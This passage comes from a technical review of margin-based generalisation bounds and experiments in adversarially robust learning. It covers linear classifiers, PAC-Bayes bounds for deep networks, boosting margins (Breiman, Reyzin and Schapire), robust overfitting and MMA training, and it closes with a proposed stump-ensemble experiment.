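$$\frac{\max_i\|x_i\|_\infty\|w^*\|_1\sqrt{\ln d}+\epsilon\|w^*\|_1}{\sqrt n}\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{\max_i\|x_i\|_2\|w^*\|_2+\epsilon\sqrt d\,\|w^*\|_2}{\sqrt n}$$

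for r = 1 and r = 2 respectively. As printed, the proposition has a flaw. It requires only that w* give the right sign, so dividing w* by a thousand would make the bound a thousand times smaller without changing any decision. The argument works if w* is large enough to have a robust margin of at least 1 everywhere. The maximiser does at least as well as w* on the training set, so no training example has a robust margin below 1, and only the complexity term remains.

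The table gives this term, calculated from the complexity bounds and multiplied by √n, for 512 input values. All nonzero weights and inputs have size 1.

| Nonzero true weights | Nonzero input values | Absolute sum fixed | Euclidean length fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 512 | 30 + 4ε | 91 + 45ε |
| 4 | 4 | 30 + 4ε | 8 + 45ε |
| 512 | 4 | 3,813 + 512ε | 91 + 512ε |
| 512 | 512 | 3,813 + 512ε | 1,024 + 512ε |

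Suppose all 512 input values are nonzero but only 4 of them matter. With 10,000 examples and epsilon at 0.5, fixing the absolute sum guarantees a robust error below about 36%. Fixing the Euclidean length gives a bound above 100%, which guarantees nothing. If each input instead has only 4 nonzero values, the Euclidean bound is better than the absolute-sum bound without an attacker, but worse once epsilon exceeds about 0.53.

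With 512 true weights and sparse inputs, the Euclidean length is the better choice even under attack, so the advice to match the norm to the attack does not always hold. The score in this case is at most 4 and the attacker subtracts 512ε, so a robust margin of 1 requires ε below about 0.006. At such values of ε, the attack adds at most 3 to either column.

Because the ensemble weights add up to 1, a weighted vote resembles the case with a fixed absolute sum, where each base classifier's vote is one input value. This is why the vote bound grows only with the logarithm of |H|. The epsilon term doesn't carry over to votes because the attacker can change them only by changing pixels.

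### The same margin objective, different results

The training algorithm can implicitly determine the norm. For linear classifiers, Tsilivis and colleagues extend Li and colleagues' result on adversarial training from gradient descent to other algorithms, assuming infinitely small steps. Each algorithm maximises the minimum robust margin relative to its own norm, which is the Euclidean length of the weights for gradient descent and the sum of their absolute values for coordinate descent. Gradient descent also tends towards a small sum of absolute values in a diagonal linear network, where each weight is the difference of two squared parameters. For this model, the proof establishes only a stationary point, which may not be optimal.

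They compared these three learners on artificial data. For each data set, they measured the largest epsilon at which some linear classifier is perfectly robust, then trained at smaller values. With 4 true weights and dense inputs, coordinate descent and the diagonal network already generalised better than ordinary gradient descent without an attacker, and their advantage was greater at a quarter of the largest epsilon.

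When the true weights and the inputs were both dense, the three learners generalised about equally well without an attacker. Under attack, with few training examples, their robust generalisation gaps differed by more than 20 percentage points, and gradient descent had the largest gap. This doesn't follow from the bounds, since the Euclidean column of the table is no worse for dense data. With dense true weights and very sparse inputs, coordinate descent had no advantage even under attack, as expected. The learners become more alike as epsilon approaches its largest possible value, where they all reach the same classifier.

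Tsilivis and colleagues then trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 2s from 7s. Without an attacker, gradient descent and sign gradient descent generalised about equally well. Under attack at epsilon 0.2, sign gradient descent was 4.11 percentage points more accurate on test images, averaged over three runs, and it avoided the late decline in robust test accuracy that gradient descent showed.

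Gradient descent and sign gradient descent had both reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images. Both networks therefore appeared to have a positive minimum robust margin, though a stronger attack might have shown otherwise. That property alone doesn't explain how well they did on new images. The size of the margin relative to the right norm might explain it, but nobody knows which norm is right for a deep network. When Tsilivis and colleagues switched to convolutional networks with bias terms, gradient descent did better than sign gradient descent. The difference grew with larger epsilon and with fewer training examples.

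### Deep networks

Xiao, Sun and Luo (2023), in *PAC-Bayesian Spectrally-Normalized Bounds for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, prove a bound for deep ReLU networks that uses the true worst case in the ball, not a surrogate. An earlier bound by Farnia and colleagues covered particular attack methods and became infinite unless the loss had a steep enough gradient near all the data. Xiao and colleagues need no such assumption. For a network with L layers of at most h neurons, inputs of Euclidean length at most B and a Euclidean attacker, the robust error on new data exceeds $s^{\mathrm{rob}}_\gamma$ by at most a constant times

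$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+\epsilon)^2\,L^2h\ln(Lh)\,\Phi}{\gamma^2 n}},\qquad \Phi=\prod_{i=1}^{L}\|W_i\|_2^2\;\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_i\|_F^2}{\|W_i\|_2^2}$$

apart from a small confidence term. Here $\|W_i\|_2$ is the most that layer i's weight matrix can stretch an input, and $\|W_i\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Multiplying a layer's weights by ten raises γ and √Φ by the same factor, so it doesn't change the bound.

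The robust bound differs from the ordinary one only in that B becomes B + ε. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the extra terms in earlier robust bounds came from the mathematics and don't explain why robust generalisation is so poor. This looks right for CIFAR-10. An image has a Euclidean length of at most 55.4, and the l-infinity ball at epsilon 8/255 reaches 1.74 from its centre, so the attack raises the bound by about 3% for a given network. Yet Yin and colleagues cite a network with about 96% robust accuracy on the training images and 47% on the test images, a much wider gap than in ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the difference may lie in Φ, which depends on the trained network.

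Their disagreement with Yin and colleagues over dimension is smaller than it seems. An l-infinity attack can move an input a Euclidean distance of ε√d, which is small compared with a dense image but large compared with a sparse input. In the second row of the table, for example, the attack can raise the Euclidean bound from 8 to more than 30.

For networks of realistic size, the bound is uninformative. The lead of one score over another is at most √2 times B times the product of the layers' stretch factors, so no training example can have a margin γ above that. Each ratio in Φ is at least 1. Putting these facts together, the square root can't be smaller than

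$$\sqrt{\frac{L^3h\ln(Lh)}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 examples, this is about 1 for three layers of 512 neurons and 3.3 for five layers of 1,000. An error can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing even in this ideal case unless the constant in front is well below 1. A real network's margins are much smaller than the ideal.

The average of five fully connected networks is one network five times as wide, so the theorem also covers ensembles that average scores, but it gives them an even larger bound. Xiao and colleagues mention one informative bound, which Mustafa and colleagues proved in 2023, but it applies to stochastic networks, whose parameters are random.

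### Majority votes and PAC-Bayes

The PAC-Bayes method behind that theorem seems well suited to ensembles, because it deals with a distribution Q over classifiers. In its basic form, it bounds the average error of a classifier drawn at random from Q. The bound is the average training error plus a term that grows with the KL divergence of Q from a distribution fixed before seeing the data. With two classes, a vote weighted by Q is wrong only where classifiers holding at least half the weight are wrong, so its error is at most twice the average error of a classifier drawn from Q.

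One could apply this under attack by counting a member as wrong if any perturbation fools it. The resulting bound is valid but has the same weakness as adding up separate worst cases. For the 19 voters whose error intervals don't touch, it limits the vote's error only to 200%, although the vote is always right. According to Xiao and colleagues, Viallard and colleagues gave a PAC-Bayes analysis in 2021 in which the attack instead targets the loss of the Q-weighted majority vote.

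### What boosting can learn in principle

Other theorems concern whether robust learning is possible at all. Montasser and colleagues proved in 2019 that any class of classifiers with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable. This means that if some classifier in the class has zero robust error, some algorithm can reach a robust error close to zero given enough examples. Blum and colleagues note that this proof isn't constructive and doesn't turn an ordinary learning method into a robust one.

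The guarantee for the paper's own cascade also limits how much training data it needs. If each of the 30 classifiers that take robust accuracy from 10% to 90% needs m examples, the cascade needs at most 1,200m. This bound is higher than 30m because later rounds discard the examples that earlier classifiers already handle. With 50,000 examples per classifier, the limit is 60 million examples.

The base classifiers must also be very accurate on unperturbed inputs. In this example, each may have a clean error of at most 0.5% on the data it receives. Blum and colleagues relax this limit to about 1.7% with another layer of boosting. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in earlier sections had clean errors of 13% or more, so these guarantees don't apply to them.

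### A bound for MRBoost's output

None of these papers states a bound for MRBoost, but for a finite set of base classifiers a simple one follows by counting. After T rounds, the output is an equal vote of T classifiers from H, so there are at most $|H|^T$ possible outputs. For each of them, any example either has a perturbation that defeats the vote or doesn't. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all possible outputs together, gives with 95% confidence

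$$\text{robust error on new data}\;\le\;\text{robust error on training data}+\sqrt{\frac{T\ln|H|+3}{2n}}$$

This holds for any epsilon, and for averaged scores as well as votes. With 100 of the stumps described above and 50,000 examples, the square root is 0.09, small enough to be informative. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. If each takes 32 bits, ln|H| is about 250 million. The square root for five such networks is then 111.

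The counting bound doesn't involve the margin. To bring it in, we can repeat Schapire and colleagues' proof with robust margins. The small vote now has to stay close to the full one at every perturbed version of an example, not just at one input. If there are |B| perturbations, this takes about

$$N=\frac{8\ln(n|B|)}{\gamma^2}$$

voters. The resulting bound is the counting bound with N in place of T and $s^{\mathrm{rob}}_\gamma$ in place of the robust training error, for two classes and a threshold fixed in advance. (Yin and colleagues mention earlier bounds by Attias and colleagues that also assume finitely many perturbations.)

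Large margins improve this guarantee only when the ensemble has more than N members. For the stumps, with 17 possible shifts per feature and γ = 0.5, N is about 1,250. On the CIFAR-10 pixel grid, N is about 70,000 even if γ is 1, the largest possible margin. Zhang and colleagues boosted five networks, so a larger margin does not improve the guarantee for their ensemble, though a better proof might lower N.

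Abernethy and colleagues mention two ways to bound the error of their boosted ensembles, one based on the number of boosting rounds and the other on margins. They include neither bound and rely on experiments instead, because existing bounds for deep networks are "overly loose" even without an attacker.

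## Whether larger margins go with better robustness on new data

The bounds guarantee nothing for networks of realistic size, so only experiments can show whether large margins help on new data. The oldest experiments tested ordinary boosting, where there is no attacker and the minimum margin is easy to calculate.

### Breiman's test

Schapire and colleagues attributed AdaBoost's low test error to its large margins on the training data. If they were right, an algorithm that produces larger margins should have even lower test error. Breiman (1999), in *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, tested this prediction with arc-gv, an algorithm whose minimum margin converges to the largest attainable value.

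Arc-gv works like AdaBoost but takes different steps. If r is the new classifier's payoff and ρ is the ensemble's minimum margin so far, the step is

$$\alpha=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}-\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

AdaBoost uses only the first term, so its step for a classifier with a payoff of 0.6 is always 0.69. Arc-gv's step is also 0.69 when the minimum margin is zero, but it is only 0.14 when the minimum margin is 0.5.

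Breiman used arc-gv and AdaBoost to boost decision trees with a fixed number of leaves. Arc-gv produced larger margins but had a higher test error on almost every data set. He concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete. The result was also hard to reconcile with his own theory, since the same paper contains his bound in favour of a large minimum margin.

### Deeper trees

Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, repeated the test with 16-leaf trees. They needed 500 rounds to get clearly larger margins from arc-gv, where Breiman had needed 100. Each cell gives AdaBoost's result first and then arc-gv's, averaged over ten random splits of the data:

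| Data | Test error (%) | Minimum margin | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 → 3.04 | 0.61 → 0.64 | 7.86 → 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 → 7.69 | 0.77 → 0.97 | 7.23 → 8.89 |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 0.96 → 1.76 | 0.88 → 0.95 | 7.41 → 7.47 |
| Handwritten 4 or 9 | 2.04 → 2.38 | 0.49 → 0.53 | 6.70 → 7.39 |
| Splice | 3.18 → 3.45 | 0.42 → 0.46 | 6.67 → 7.12 |

Arc-gv has the larger minimum margin and the higher test error on all five data sets. Reyzin and Schapire attribute the higher error to the depth of its trees. Breiman had fixed the number of leaves, but a deeper tree with the same number of leaves applies more tests before making some of its predictions, so it can single out small groups of training examples. Allowing greater depth also allows many more tree shapes. The margin bound gets worse as the class of base classifiers gets larger, so it doesn't guarantee that larger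 margins will help if they come from more complex trees.

They checked this by comparing each tree's test error with its training error. The difference was larger for arc-gv's trees on every data set, for example 9.9 percentage points against 8.9 on ionosphere.

This explanation is plausible but fits some rows better than others. On the 1s and 7s, the two algorithms' trees are almost equally deep, and the difference between test and training error is about the same (2.0 points against 1.9), yet arc-gv's test error is nearly twice the other algorithm's. The ionosphere row is the most striking but also the least reliable, because each of its test sets had only 36 examples.

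### Lower margins on most examples

Decision stumps all have the same complexity, so Reyzin and Schapire ran the comparison again with stumps, for 100 rounds and with 100 repetitions:

| Data | Test error (%) | Minimum margin | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.29 → 4.15 | −0.06 → −0.01 | 0.27 → 0.07 |
| Ionosphere | 9.58 → 10.27 | 0.03 → 0.01 | 0.20 → 0.09 |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | 1.10 → 1.12 | 0.06 → 0.03 | 0.36 → 0.14 |
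| Handwritten 4 or 9 | 6.28 → 6.38 | −0.07 → −0.02 | 0.20 → 0.05 |
| Splice | 6.79 → 7.22 | −0.07 → −0.01 | 0.21 → 0.06 |

Arc-gv now has the larger minimum margin on only three of the five data sets, and its average margin is less than half of AdaBoost's on all five. On splice, it raised the minimum margin by 0.06 and lowered the average by 0.15. Its test error is higher on four data sets, but by at most 0.7 points. With more rounds, the margins and errors of the two algorithms start to converge.

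The bound of Schapire and colleagues depends on the share of examples with margins below a threshold, so it is consistent with these results. Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues later proved a sharper bound than Breiman's, using a threshold that depends on the whole margin distribution. They concluded that the minimum margin may not be crucial. In their experiments, AdaBoost usually had a lower test error than LP-AdaBoost, which maximises the minimum margin by linear programming.

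A larger minimum margin may come from more complex base classifiers or from lower margins on most of the data, so anyone maximising it should check for both. Both seem at least as likely under attack as without it, since networks of the same size can compute functions of very different complexity, and a few bad labels can determine the minimum. Breiman's result is more of a warning about the stated objective than about MRBoost.NN, which minimises an average loss. Reyzin and Schapire suggest maximising the average or median margin instead.

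### 1,344 networks under attack

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, made a much larger comparison, this time of single networks under attack. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with epsilon at 8/255 and varied eight choices:

- the architecture (ResNet-18 or one of two WideResNets)
- the training method (ordinary training, adversarial training, TRADES or MART)
- the number of attack steps in training (1 or 10)
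- the optimiser (with or without AWP)
- the batch size (32, 64, 128 or 256)
- data augmentation (with or without)
- extra training data (with or without)
- early stopping (with or without)

This gives 1,344 combinations, because ordinary training has no attack steps to vary. Kim and colleagues attacked every network with ten-step PGD on the training and test images. The robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images, ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images, but none of those exceeded 65% on the test images.

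They then calculated various measures on the training data and checked which ones correlated with the gap. One was the average probability margin, which is the network's probability for the true class minus its highest probability for any other class, averaged over the training images. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of networks in which the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap.

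| Average probability margin | Correlation with the gap | Correlation with robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At attacked training images | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| At unmodified training images | 0.24 | −0.14 |

A correlation of 0.79 means that in about nine out of ten pairs of networks, the one with larger margins under attack also had the larger gap. Kim and colleagues conclude that enlarging the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalisation, and that researchers should reconsider margin maximisation as a goal.

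### A larger gap with better robustness

The margin's correlation with the gap is less bad for large margins than it sounds, because a network can have both a larger gap and higher robust test accuracy. Suppose network A has a robust accuracy of 60% on the training images and 50% on the test images, and network B has 90% and 55%. B's gap is 35 points and A's is 10, but B is more robust on new images. The margin's correlation of 0.60 with robust test accuracy shows that this combination is common in the data of Kim and colleagues.

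Some of the correlation with the gap also follows from how the gap is defined, as robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy. A network with large margins at attacked training images usually has high robust training accuracy, which widens the gap unless robust test accuracy rises too. A small gap doesn't by itself show that a network is robust, since a network with no robustness at all has a gap of zero. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) still treats a smaller gap as better robust generalisation, though it also reports robust test accuracy.

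But the correlation of 0.60 doesn't show that larger margins improve robustness either. By the count above, 192 of the 1,344 networks had ordinary training, so about a quarter of all pairs compare one of these with an adversarially trained network. The ordinary network will nearly always have the lower margin under attack and lower robust accuracy. These pairs raise the correlation but give no evidence about how two adversarially trained networks compare.

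Kim and colleagues came closer to that question with a regression on the more robust networks. They predicted the gap from the average cross-entropy at attacked training images and one other measure. Depending on the other measure, the two explained 86% to 91% of the variation in the gap, but 4% to 48% of the variation in robust test accuracy. Adding a measure to a regression can't make the fit worse, so the attacked loss by itself explained at most 4% of the variation in robust test accuracy. Among these networks, how well a network fit the training images under attack predicted the gap well but, at least in a straight-line fit, was almost no help in predicting robustness on new images.

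A straight line fits badly because the relationship changes direction. The networks with high robust test accuracy had a training loss under attack between 0.5 and 1.0. A network with a much higher loss hasn't learned to resist the attack, and one with a much lower loss has probably overfitted.

### Networks with the same training loss

To separate the margin from the quality of the fit, Kim and colleagues grouped the networks by attacked training loss, in steps of 0.1, and calculated the correlations within each group. The margin's correlation with the gap fell from 0.79 to 0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.16 across groups. So among networks that fit the attacked training images about equally well, those with larger average margins are hardly more likely to have larger gaps.

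This comparison can't rule out that margins matter, though, because grouping networks by loss removes most of the differences in margin that we wanted to study. The probability margin and the cross-entropy are computed from the same probabilities, and two networks with almost the same average loss can't have very different average margins.

The best predictor of the gap within the groups was how steeply the loss changes with the input at unmodified training images. Networks with steeper losses tended to have smaller gaps (correlation −0.35), which is surprising if robustness means insensitivity to the input. But steeper losses also went with slightly lower robust test accuracy across all the networks, so the gap and robustness on new images again ranked the networks differently.

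The correlations also depend heavily on which networks are compared. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) points out that averaging over many training settings can hide the settings where a measure fails. When Kim and colleagues varied early stopping and kept the other seven choices fixed, the margin's correlation with the gap averaged 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.71, so in some settings the network with the larger margin had the smaller gap.

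### Averages and minimums

These results concern the average margin, which can rise while the minimum falls. Kim and colleagues also tested 1/γ², where γ is the margin that 10% of the training images fall below. Measured at attacked images, 1/γ² had a correlation of 0.35 with the gap and 0.61 with robust test accuracy.

Squaring γ removes its sign, so a network whose 10th-percentile margin is −0.5 gets the same value, 4, as one where it is 0.5. The 10th percentile is negative whenever robust training accuracy is below 90%, which is true of many of these networks. A higher value of the measure means a larger margin when γ is negative but a smaller one when γ is positive, so we can't learn from these correlations whether raising the lowest margins helps.

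Boundary thickness, a measure of width in the input space, gave more encouraging results. It is roughly the distance over which a network's prediction shifts from one class to another between an image and an adversarial version of it. Among networks with an attacked training loss of at most 1.5, thicker boundaries went with smaller gaps (correlation −0.50), but the correlation over all the networks was close to zero. This suggests that distance in the input and lead in the scores may have different effects, though boundary thickness is again an average.

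Kim and colleagues also examined more than 100 published networks from RobustBench, for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and again found that larger average margins went with larger gaps. These results apply to MRBoost only by analogy, because neither these networks nor the other 1,344 are boosted ensembles.

### Robust overfitting

The overfitting seen earlier in adversarial training shows the same pattern within a single training run. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, named it robust overfitting and found that the loss on attacked training images keeps falling all the while. The table compares the lowest error on attacked test images at any point in training with the error at the end:

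| Data | Attack | Lowest error (%) | Final error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | l-infinity, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues first reduced the learning rate at epoch 100, and the error was lowest shortly afterward. Choosing the checkpoint by test error can hardly explain an 8-point difference.

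Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor changes in network size prevented the overfitting. Weight penalties and data augmentation helped to varying degrees, but none of these remedies alone improved much on early stopping. With early stopping, plain adversarial training matched the robust accuracy of TRADES, which had been considered a clear advance. Much of the apparent progress in training methods had therefore come from choosing a good checkpoint.

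A falling loss on attacked images implies growing margins. If m is the true class's lead over its closest rival in the scores and there are K classes, then the cross-entropy of one example satisfies

$$\ln(1+e^{-m})\;\le\;\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}\;\le\;\ln\big(1+(K-1)e^{-m}\big)$$

With ten classes, a loss of 1 means a lead between −0.54 and 1.66, and a loss of 0.1 means a lead between 2.25 and 4.45. An example's margin therefore grows when its loss falls from 1 to 0.1. Later in training, these margins mostly grow while robustness on new images declines.

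This is a particular problem for the minimum robust margin, which is positive only if every attacked training image is classified correctly. For a single CIFAR-10 network, achieving this usually means training well past the point where robust test accuracy is highest. Schmidt and colleagues had already seen such a case in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), where a wide network fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set under attack and still had a large robust generalisation gap. On MNIST, by contrast, the gap was small and robust test accuracy was around 90%.

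Zhang and colleagues used the best checkpoint of each network in their main boosting experiment, so the networks probably had not yet fitted all the attacked training images. If so, their best ensemble may well have had a negative minimum robust margin. The objective is interesting for ensembles because voting might in principle achieve a positive minimum without overfitting any single member, but experiments on single networks can't show whether it does.

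The cause of robust overfitting is still unclear. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) examines a possible link with memorised examples, which the network predicts with high confidence. In ordinary training, removing such examples raised their training loss by only 0.01, as though further training on them was unnecessary. In adversarial training, the network became confident about the original and attacked versions of an image at the same time. If such memorisation produces many of the large margins late in training, it would explain why they don't carry over to new images. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes robust generalisation as a persistent challenge.

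### Enlarging margins directly

So far the margins were a by-product of training. Some methods try to enlarge them deliberately, and the most direct one works with the input margin. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, minimise

$$\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\max\big(0,\;d_{\max}-d(x_i,y_i)\big)\;+\;\beta\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}}\ell(x_j,y_j)$$

where d is the input margin, d_max a cap, ℓ an ordinary classification loss and β its weight. Correctly classified examples count only until their input margin reaches the cap. Misclassified examples have no input margin to enlarge, so the network just learns to classify them.

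For each correctly classified image, the program runs PGD to find a promising direction and then searches along it for the point where the prediction changes, so each image in effect gets its own epsilon. It then takes a gradient step that lowers the loss at that point, which moves the decision boundary further from the image. Ding and colleagues prove that this increases the input margin if the point is the nearest one on the boundary, which PGD can't guarantee.

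MMA training has an average objective because it sums each image's shortfall from the margin cap. Suppose the cap is 12/255 and there are five images. Classifier A has an input margin of 6/255 on each, while classifier B has 12/255 on four and 1/255 on the fifth. The total shortfall is 30/255 for A and 11/255 for B, so B scores better on the MMA objective. At epsilon 4/255, A is right on all five images and B on four. At epsilon 8/255, A is right on none and B is still right on four.

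On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Ding and colleagues report that their MMA networks had higher robust accuracy than adversarially trained networks, averaged over a range of perturbation sizes. The MMA networks also matched the best adversarially trained networks, those with a carefully chosen epsilon, and even ensembles of adversarially trained networks. This is the best evidence here that enlarging a margin can help on new images. However, it concerns the average distance to the boundary, and the result may depend on the attack used. Kim and colleagues compared PGD-10 with AutoAttack on 30 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and found that the two attacks gave nearly proportional gaps for all but two, one of which was the MMA network.

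Results for methods that give extra weight to examples with small margins need the same caution. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GAIR beat plain adversarial training under PGD-20 but did worse under AutoAttack, where MART's advantage also shrank by more than half.

Larger input margins seem to do little for ordinary test accuracy. In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) note that Elsayed and colleagues trained networks to have measurably larger margins without significantly improving test accuracy. Mouton and colleagues also examined 550 public networks, all trained to nearly zero loss, so differences in how well the networks fit their data don't distort the comparison. The average input margin didn't predict test accuracy on most of the tasks.

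The margin did become a good predictor when Mouton and colleagues measured it only along the few directions in which the data vary most. The nearest boundary usually lies in a direction in which real images hardly vary, such as brightening the black border of a handwritten digit. Such boundaries matter little for ordinary test images, but an attacker can change an image in those directions, so the restricted margin can't replace the full one for measuring robustness.

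*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) adds that mislabelled training images have especially small input margins. If the same is true of vote margins, the smallest margin in a training set with labelling errors will often belong to a mislabelled image.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

None of these studies compares the minimum robust margin of ensembles with their robust accuracy on new data. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 ways of fine-tuning pretrained networks, but it varies the architecture, pretraining and loss, and measures the networks' robustness to new kinds of perturbation.

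A good experiment would keep the ensemble members fixed and change only their weights, so that more complex base classifiers couldn't explain a difference. One could train a large set of decision stumps and combine them in four ways:

- with equal weights
- with the weights that maximise the minimum robust margin
- with the weights that maximise the average robust margin
- with the weights that maximise the 5th percentile of the robust margins

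Stumps are a good starting point because their worst-case margins can be computed exactly, so a weak attack can't distort the result. To find the second set of weights, one would solve the linear program over the perturbations recorded so far, add the worst perturbation for the new weights, and repeat until the minimum margin stops falling.

The data should be easy enough for all four ensembles to reach 100% robust accuracy on the training set, so that they differ in margin size rather than training accuracy. If two ensembles differ in robustness on 3% of 10,000 test examples, the standard error of the difference in their robust accuracy is about 0.17 percentage points. Repeating the experiment on many random training sets would show how much the result depends on the training data, and a second run with 1% of the labels changed would show how much it depends on clean labels.

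If the weights that maximize the minimum margin gave the best robust accuracy on new data, that would directly support the objective of Zhang and colleagues. If the weights that maximize the average or the 5th percentile of the margins did better, Breiman's finding would extend to the adversarial setting. If all four ensembles did equally well, the size of the margin would matter little once it is positive.

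A link between larger margins and better robustness on new data would be harder to test for in neural networks, because on CIFAR-10 most networks that fit every attacked training image are already overfitted. One would have to use early-stopped networks and first check whether any weighting of them has a positive minimum robust margin.
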